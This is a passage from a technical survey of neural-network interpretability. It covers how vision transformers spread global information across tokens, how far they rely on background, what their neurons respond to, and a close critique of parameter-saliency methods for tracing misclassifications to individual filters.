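The single-patch tests apply the network's final classifier, which was trained only on the CLS token, to a patch token instead. If that token still described only its own patch, such as a patch of plain sky, the classifier should fail, but it was right about three quarters of the time. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the ViT learns to spread information about the whole picture across all its tokens in the last block, much as many CNNs are designed to average their final maps over all positions.

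This departs from a 2021 study by Raghu and colleagues comparing ViT and CNN representations. They suggested that ViT tokens stay strongly tied to their positions throughout the network, and that mixing them at the end would require an explicit pooling step. The two results are partly compatible, because a token can hold enough information about the whole image to identify its class and still keep traces of its own patch. The accuracy figures establish that the class can be read from most tokens, but not the stronger claim that all tokens hold roughly the same information.

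Later work found global information outside the CLS token well before the last block. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues reported that a small fraction of patch tokens in several ViTs have abnormally large values partway through the network. Most belong to plain background patches that contain little information their neighbours lack. Simple classifiers recovered a patch's position and pixels less well from these tokens than from ordinary ones, but identified the image's class better. The network apparently reuses these patches' tokens to store information about the whole image. Adding a few empty tokens, called registers, before training eliminated the abnormal patch tokens. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang and colleagues traced the large values to a small set of neurons and moved them into an extra token without retraining.

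The tests on ViT-B16 could not have ruled out such storage. Withholding the CLS token removes one place where global information might collect, but the patches could still exchange information and gather it in a few of their own tokens. Darcet and colleagues found the abnormal tokens only in the larger DINOv2 models, so ViT-B16, a base-sized model, may have had none. In larger ViTs, most patches stay local until the last layer, but some do not.

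### Backgrounds and textures

Some neurons respond to surroundings. One in layer 6 of ViT-B16 is active for grass together with snow, and in a photograph of a wolf its map lights up everywhere except on the wolf. To see how much such information matters, Ghiasi and colleagues took ImageNet pictures that come with a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the labelled object. They masked either the inside of the box or everything outside it. The table gives normalized top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's five highest-ranked:

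| Network | Background only | Foreground only | Full picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L16 | 33.69% | 96.18% | 99.57% |
| ViT-B16 | 31.59% | 95.64% | 99.22% |
| ViT-L32 | 31.07% | 93.89% | 99.32% |
| ViT-B32 | 28.10% | 93.91% | 98.44% |
| ResNet-152 | 19.68% | 90.74% | 98.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.69% | 89.69% | 98.00% |
| DenseNet121 | 17.53% | 89.58% | 96.55% |
| MobileNetv2 | 15.94% | 86.84% | 96.09% |

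The ViTs are more accurate than ResNet-50 when given only the background, and they also lose less accuracy when the background is removed. ViT-B16 drops by 3.6 percentage points, and ResNet-50 by 8.3.

Ghiasi and colleagues point out that a rectangle around a wolf also contains some of the snow at its feet. The "foreground only" pictures therefore include some background, and ViTs may be better at using it. Masking the object separates it from the background more cleanly, although the blank rectangle still shows the object's size and proportions.

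The pictures also came from ImageNet's training set, which explains the near-perfect scores on full pictures. A network that has partly memorized a training photograph might identify it from the background without having learned anything general about where wolves live. The large gap in the table may also be partly due to differences in training. The ViTs had probably trained on more pictures than the CNNs, since the ViT-B16 scored 84.20% in the spatial tests, several points above what a base-sized ViT reached when Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained it on ImageNet alone. The CNNs came from a standard library whose usual models were trained only on ImageNet.

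The same doubt applies to the texture test. Earlier work had shown that CNNs rely heavily on fine texture, so Ghiasi and colleagues blurred ImageNet test images by filtering out fine detail. The ResNets' accuracy fell steeply, while the ViTs' fell much less. This comparison at least used images outside the training set.

### From colours to objects

The synthetic pictures progress from textures in early layers to whole objects in deeper ones, much as they do in CNNs. Ghiasi and colleagues judged this by looking at the pictures.

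In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) ran about 113,000 images through four ViTs with different kinds of training and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. An automatic tool then labelled each neuron with whichever of 20,000 common English words best matched its most activating images, using a CLIP model to measure the match. Colours were the largest group of labels in the first layer, where 19 neurons of the ordinary ViT were labelled "green". By the last layer, colours had almost vanished, and objects, animals and plants dominated. The number of different labels roughly doubled from the early layers to the late ones. A ResNet-50 showed the same progression, with more emphasis on textures in its middle layers.

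The check is limited because Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the neurons in each layer whose label fitted better than that layer's average, somewhat over 300 of 768. Their results show what the easily labelled neurons respond to, but not whether some layers are easier to interpret than others. They also labelled the feed-forward layer's compressed output rather than the 3,072 numbers inside it. Still, the order from colours to objects appears in both studies, and Kim and colleagues found it again when they annotated about 6,600 dictionary entries by hand.

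### Neurons for morbidity, music and "from above"

ViTs trained as part of a CLIP model have a different kind of neuron, which responds to objects that look nothing alike but share a theme. Ghiasi and colleagues describe one neuron in layer 10 as responding to morbidity. Its synthetic picture shows what look like skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activate it include bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. They describe another neuron as responding to music. Its synthetic picture shows a disco ball, and the photographs that activate it include loudspeakers, a record player and a performer.

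Other neurons seem to match words that are not nouns. One responds to scenes viewed from a high vantage point, as in "from above", and another to many instances of the same thing, whether people or objects. A neuron in layer 5 responds to pictures divided into panels with sharp borders, such as an iPod at successive stages of disassembly. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that this neuron helps match images to captions such as "before and after" or "step-by-step".

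They did not find such neurons in ViTs trained only to classify, and they attribute the difference to captions, which describe far more than 1,000 object names can. Dorszewski and colleagues' labels give this some support. In the late layers of their CLIP model, about a quarter of the labelled neurons related to activities, more than in the other ViTs. But CLIP models also train on different and much more varied pictures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language. Such neurons do not require a transformer either, since in 2021 Goh and colleagues had described one in a CNN-based CLIP model that responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to his written name.

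### What a handful of top images can show

The evidence for the morbidity neuron is one synthetic picture and seven of the ten ImageNet photographs that activate it most. This is good evidence that the neuron can respond to varied morbid things, but it leaves open whether it responds to most of them, or whether it also responds, a little less strongly, to something unrelated such as Halloween sweets or dark red fabric. The top ten photographs are a tiny fraction of the collection, and a neuron's maximum activation puts very little constraint on its other activations, as Geirhos and colleagues proved for synthetic images.

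In a 2021 experiment, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well such pictures help people predict what excites a unit. People looked at images that strongly excited a unit of InceptionV1, then tried to pick which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time after looking at synthetic images and 92% after looking at natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. The photographs that Ghiasi and colleagues place beside each synthetic picture may therefore be more informative than the synthetic picture itself.

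That task used photographs from the extremes of the unit's range. Later the same year, Zimmermann and colleagues set a harder one to test whether people understood what in a picture caused the response. Participants had to say which of two patches would change the unit's activation more if covered. They were right 60% of the time without any visualization, 68% with synthetic images and 66 to 67% with alternatives such as natural photographs. A map of where the neuron fires, as in the lizard example, addresses this question more directly than either kind of picture.

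Both experiments used a CNN. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues extended the photograph-picking task to nine networks, including ViTs, and found that none was easier for people to interpret than InceptionV1, which was then almost ten years old. This seems to conflict with Cammarata's report that newer architectural features make neurons cleaner, though Cammarata also used better tools than a grid of top images.

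## Parameter saliency: finding the filters behind a wrong answer

A synthetic image for a class or a neuron gives some idea of what a network has learned, but doesn't explain why it got a particular photograph wrong. To find the cause, Levin and colleagues ask which weights, rather than which pixels, would have to change to correct the answer. An engineer can then repair the network by retraining or removing a faulty filter, but can't control the pixels of the next photograph.

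### Scoring every filter

The computation has three steps. The first takes the size of the loss gradient for every weight $\theta_i$, on an image $x$ with correct label $y$:

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial L(x,y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

The image has to come from outside the training set, because training has already pushed the gradients on its own images close to zero. ResNet-50 has more than 20 million weights, so the second step averages these sizes over each filter, where $\alpha_k$ is the set of weights in filter $k$:

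$$\bar{s}_k = \frac{1}{|\alpha_k|}\sum_{i \in \alpha_k} s_i$$

A ranking by this average would favour early filters on almost every image. Levin and colleagues suggest several reasons: edges and textures occur in most photographs, early layers have fewer filters to share the work, and the effects of early filters build up through the later layers. The third step therefore compares each filter with its own usual score:

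$$\hat{s}_k = \frac{\bar{s}_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of filter $k$'s score over the whole validation set, a collection of labelled photographs kept out of training. Some invented numbers show the effect:

| | Raw score on this image | Usual mean | Standard deviation | Standardized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter | 0.300 | 0.280 | 0.040 | 0.5 |
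| Late filter | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 5.0 |

The early filter's raw score is fifteen times as large, but that filter scores about that high on any image. The late filter's score is five standard deviations above its usual level, so the late filter ranks far higher. The full list of standardized scores is the image's parameter saliency profile.

The method needs the correct label, so it can diagnose only errors that somebody has already found. If the label is wrong, the method flags filters that worked correctly. One of Levin and colleagues' examples is a photograph for which they consider the network's answer better than ImageNet's label.

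A standardized score of 5 is equally rare for two filters only if their scores follow similarly shaped distributions. Wang and Sato (2023), in *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory*, found that the method ranks filters in late layers disproportionately high. On misclassified ImageNet photographs, 73.6% of the top 25 filters came from the last stage of ResNet-50, which contains about 41% of the filters. They suspect that dividing by the standard deviation causes this bias, because the standard deviation is smaller in late layers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the division gives every filter's scores the same spread over the validation set. However, more frequent extreme scores in late layers would produce the bias. Wang and Sato's alternative method estimates how improbable each filter's score is, using statistics designed for rare events such as floods.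 With this method, 50.8% of the top 25 filters came from the last stage.

### From filters back to pixels

To find what in the image provokes the top filters, Levin and colleagues multiply the scores of the top ten by 100 and leave the rest of the profile unchanged. They then compute which pixels would move the real profile towards or away from this boosted one, $s'_F$:

$$M_F = \left|\nabla_x D_C\big(\hat{s}(x,y),\, s'_F\big)\right|$$

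$D_C$ is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their magnitudes. The profile already consists of gradients, so computing the map means taking a gradient of a gradient. The result looks like an ordinary saliency map, but it is computed for a chosen set of filters instead of a class score.

Any such map may merely trace the edges in the photograph, whatever the network has learned. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replacing a network's weights with random ones and seeing whether the map changes. Levin and colleagues did this stage by stage, and their map changed. This shows that the map depends on the network's weights, but it is not evidence that the highlighted pixels caused the error.

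### Switching filters off

The simplest way to test whether a filter contributes to an error is to remove it. For every ImageNet validation image that ResNet-50 misclassified, Levin and colleagues set the weights of the top-ranked filters and the associated batch-normalization biases to zero to switch those filters off. Switching off about 30 filters worked best and corrected 12% of the images. Switching off the top 100 lowered confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters and almost nothing for the 100 lowest-ranked. Adding a little random noise to the filters instead gave similar trends.

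The fall in confidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that depends on certain filters for an answer will lose confidence in it when they are removed, whether the answer is right or wrong. When Levin and colleagues ran the same test on correctly classified images, confidence in the right class fell too. A rise in the correct class's probability on misclassified images would be stronger evidence, but this rise peaked at less than two percentage points, with about 20 filters removed, and became a loss as more were removed. The top filters clearly matter to the answer, but removing them corrects it in only about one case in eight.

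Removing the right filters can do much better. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) ran 100,000 trials, each time switching off a random 5% of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters and recording how the output changed. They then used linear regression to give every filter a score for each image. For new random sets of filters, the predicted and actual effects had an average correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for the best alternative, which tested filters one at a time. With these scores they could correct every misclassified validation image individually, lowering overall accuracy by a median of at most 0.2%. In one example, removing three filters changed the prediction from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen".

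Shah and colleagues' scores have a sign, which separates filters that push towards the right answer from those that push away from it. Parameter saliency discards the sign in its first step, so the top 30 can include filters that were helping. However, it needs far less computation and takes seconds per image. Shah and colleagues also adjusted the number of filters they removed, so the ranking alone does not explain the gap between 12% and every image.

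### Images that fail alike

If the profiles capture the reason for an error, images with similar profiles should fail in similar ways. Levin and colleagues compared 10,000 correctly classified and 10,000 misclassified images. On average, 89.0% of a correctly classified image's ten nearest neighbours were classified correctly, compared with 10.8% of a misclassified image's.

Most neighbours of a misclassified image showed a mix-up between the same two classes, sometimes in the opposite direction. For example, a Great Pyrenees that the network called a kuvasz, another large white dog, had neighbours with that error or its reverse. Among beagles and basset hounds, the neighbours were photographs taken from above or with the legs out of view, which hid the main difference between the breeds. When Levin and colleagues searched by the network's internal features instead, they found pictures with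 a similar layout, most of which the network had classified correctly.

Much of this pattern follows from the formula. With cross-entropy loss, the error signal that travels back from the output is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - y$$

where $z$ is the list of class scores before their conversion to probabilities, $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities, and $y$ here has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others. For a beagle called a basset hound, the signal is positive at "basset hound" and negative at "beagle". The reverse error swaps the signs, and taking absolute values removes that difference. The pair of confused classes is therefore in the profile from the start. The split between right and wrong answers has a similar source. When the network is confident and right, $p - y$ is close to zero and most filters score below their means, so cosine similarity will group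 such images together even if no particular filter is at fault. The dogs' hidden legs are more interesting, because no label records the camera angle, but the evidence for them is a handful of examples.

### Repairing an error with one step

Levin and colleagues also tried to repair the filters. For each of more than 10,000 misclassified images, they independently changed only the chosen filters by one step of gradient descent. Updating the top 150 filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these images as updating the whole network.

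The top filters have a built-in advantage here, since a large gradient means by definition that a small change in the weight moves the loss a lot. Levin and colleagues were aware of part of this problem and rescaled the gradients of the random and lowest-ranked filters, so that all three groups changed by the same amount. But equal steps do not make the contest equal. If $g_S$ is the gradient for the chosen filters and $r$ the length of the step, the loss changes by approximately

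$$\Delta L \approx -r\,\|g_S\|$$

The group with the larger gradient still gains more. Standardizing the scores weakens the link between a filter's rank and its raw gradient, but probably not enough to make this a strong test.

A better test is whether the repair carries over to other images. For each tuned image, Levin and colleagues found the ten nearest neighbours among misclassified photographs in ImageNet-v2, a test set collected separately by other researchers. Tuning the top filters corrected more of these neighbours than tuning random or low-ranked ones. This is evidence that the errors share causes, though the neighbours were selected for having large gradients in the same filters. The neighbours were also all misclassified to begin with, so the test could not detect correct answers that tuning made wrong. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that the targeted tuning introduced new errors,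 but don't say how many.

Wang and Sato repeated the one-step repair and corrected about half of the misclassified ImageNet images by tuning 25 filters. They then tried a simpler rule that picked filters with large gradients from the network's last stage. It did 5 to 10% better than their method and the original on every measure. So on ImageNet, a successful repair is weak evidence of where the fault lay, because late filters can compensate for faults elsewhere.

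They therefore created a case in which the early filters had to be at fault. They trained a smaller network on MNIST, which has white handwritten digits on black, and tested it on SVHN, which has colour photographs of house numbers. Tuning the last stage now had almost no effect. In the original ranking, 96% of the top 20 filters came from that stage, and tuning the filters it selected lowered confidence in the wrong class by only 2%. Tuning those selected by Wang and Sato's version lowered it by up to 6%.

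*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (Pasichnyk, 2026) reports a related failure for whole layers. An earlier version had claimed that gradients on misclassified images show which layers to retrain. Pasichnyk then tried all 35 ways of choosing three of seven layer groups in a small network, and the choice based on gradients ranked 11th, no better than chance. Repairs to the lowest-ranked layers were reliably the most harmful. The test used one network and small images, and layers are much coarser units than filters, but few studies of this kind compare their choice with every alternative.

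### The shark that became a killer whale

Levin and colleagues' main case study is a photograph of a great white shark that ResNet-50 labels "killer whale". The photograph also shows a seal and a boat, and the saliency map for the top ten filters highlights both. The network may have mistaken the seal for a killer whale. When they masked the seal, the probability of "killer whale" fell and that of "great white shark" rose, but the label stayed wrong.

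They then masked all the most salient areas, and the network gave the correct label. Extending the mask to fainter areas made the network even more confident in that label, and the scores of the original ten filters fell by 80%. Masking parts outside the salient region, such as a person or a stretch of water, made the error worse.

Finally, they pasted the seal and boat into 40 other photographs of great white sharks that the network had classified correctly. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. ImageNet's killer whale photographs often contain man-made structures that resemble the boat, so Levin and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to associate killer whales with the combination of a sea creature and such a structure.

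This is some of the paper's most persuasive evidence, because Levin and colleagues changed the suspected cause and observed the effect in new pictures. But the effect is small, and they do not report pasting in an unrelated object for comparison. They always pasted the creature and structure together, so the role of the combination is still a guess.

In a larger test, Levin and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on half of ImageNet's training photographs. In photographs from the other half that it misclassified, they masked the most salient regions outside the rectangle around the labelled object. On average, confidence in the correct class rose significantly and confidence in the wrong class fell significantly (p < 0.05 for both). Masking the same number of random pixels outside the rectangle had no significant effect on either (p = 0.854 and 0.695). The comparison favours the saliency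 map somewhat, because a solid mask hides a boat that would still be recognizable with scattered pixels masked. Random patches of the same shape would have been a stricter control. Levin and colleagues also don't give the size of the effect, and with many images even a tiny effect can be significant.

Levin and colleagues compared their maps with those of GradCAM, a widely used method that highlights the regions supporting a chosen class. Given the wrong label, GradCAM tends to highlight a whole object, and in the shark photograph it gives much less weight to the boat and sky. Parameter saliency picks out finer details, such as a dog's ears or the spots on a ray, and masking these details corrected the predicted breed or species in the examples shown. When a model mistakes a single object for another, these details are more informative than an outline of the whole animal. But they selected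 the images on which masking had a large effect, and compared the two methods by eye.

### Later uses of weight gradients

Other researchers have used weight gradients to decide what to change in a network, not necessarily to explain it. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a method for making a network forget selected training data. It computes the gradient of the loss on those data, selects the half of the weights with the largest gradients, and retrains only these, using random labels for the data to be forgotten. Ideally, the result would match a network retrained from scratch without those data. In a test that removed a random tenth of a small image collection, SalUn differed from this ideal by an average of 1.15 percentage points on four accuracy and privacy measures, compared with 2.26 for the best of seven other methods.

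SalUn can also make an image generator forget a concept. When Fan and colleagues chose the weights at random instead of by gradient, the generator produced noise for the forgotten class and worse pictures for others, so the gradients had picked out useful weights. They credit pixel saliency maps for the idea and do not cite Levin and colleagues. *Set You Straight* (2025) narrows the selection to weights that stand out across many prompts and random starts. The selection stabilizes after about 100 maps, for concepts as different as "dog" and Van Gogh's style.

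### Explaining a network through its weights

Levin and colleagues briefly tried their method on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. BERT has no filters, so they averaged the gradients over columns of its weight matrices. In one example, BERT filled in "actors" in a sentence about two architects. The three nearest sentences also stated someone's profession or nationality, and BERT filled in "actor" or "actors" in those too. They present four such examples and call the results preliminary.

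A filter or a column is a unit that the network's designers chose, and it need not correspond to one thing the network has learned to do. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which notes how little research deals with weights directly, introduced a way to learn the units instead. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this line of work to a small language model with 67 million weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

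$$W \approx \sum_c \vec{U}_c \vec{V}_c^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one pattern in its input, $\vec{V}_c$, and adds one pattern to its output, $\vec{U}_c$. An optimization procedure finds pieces so that the model needs only a few of them for any given text. The model's output must also stay roughly the same when any combination of the others is removed, including combinations that an adversary picks to change it the most. This is a much harder test than switching off the 30 filters with the largest gradients, because it checks whether the remaining pieces are sufficient.

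Ghiasi and colleagues could not get readable pictures from the attention layers of a ViT, but Bushnaq and colleagues found interpretable pieces in the attention layers of their model. They also used the pieces to rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts words for emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as intended.
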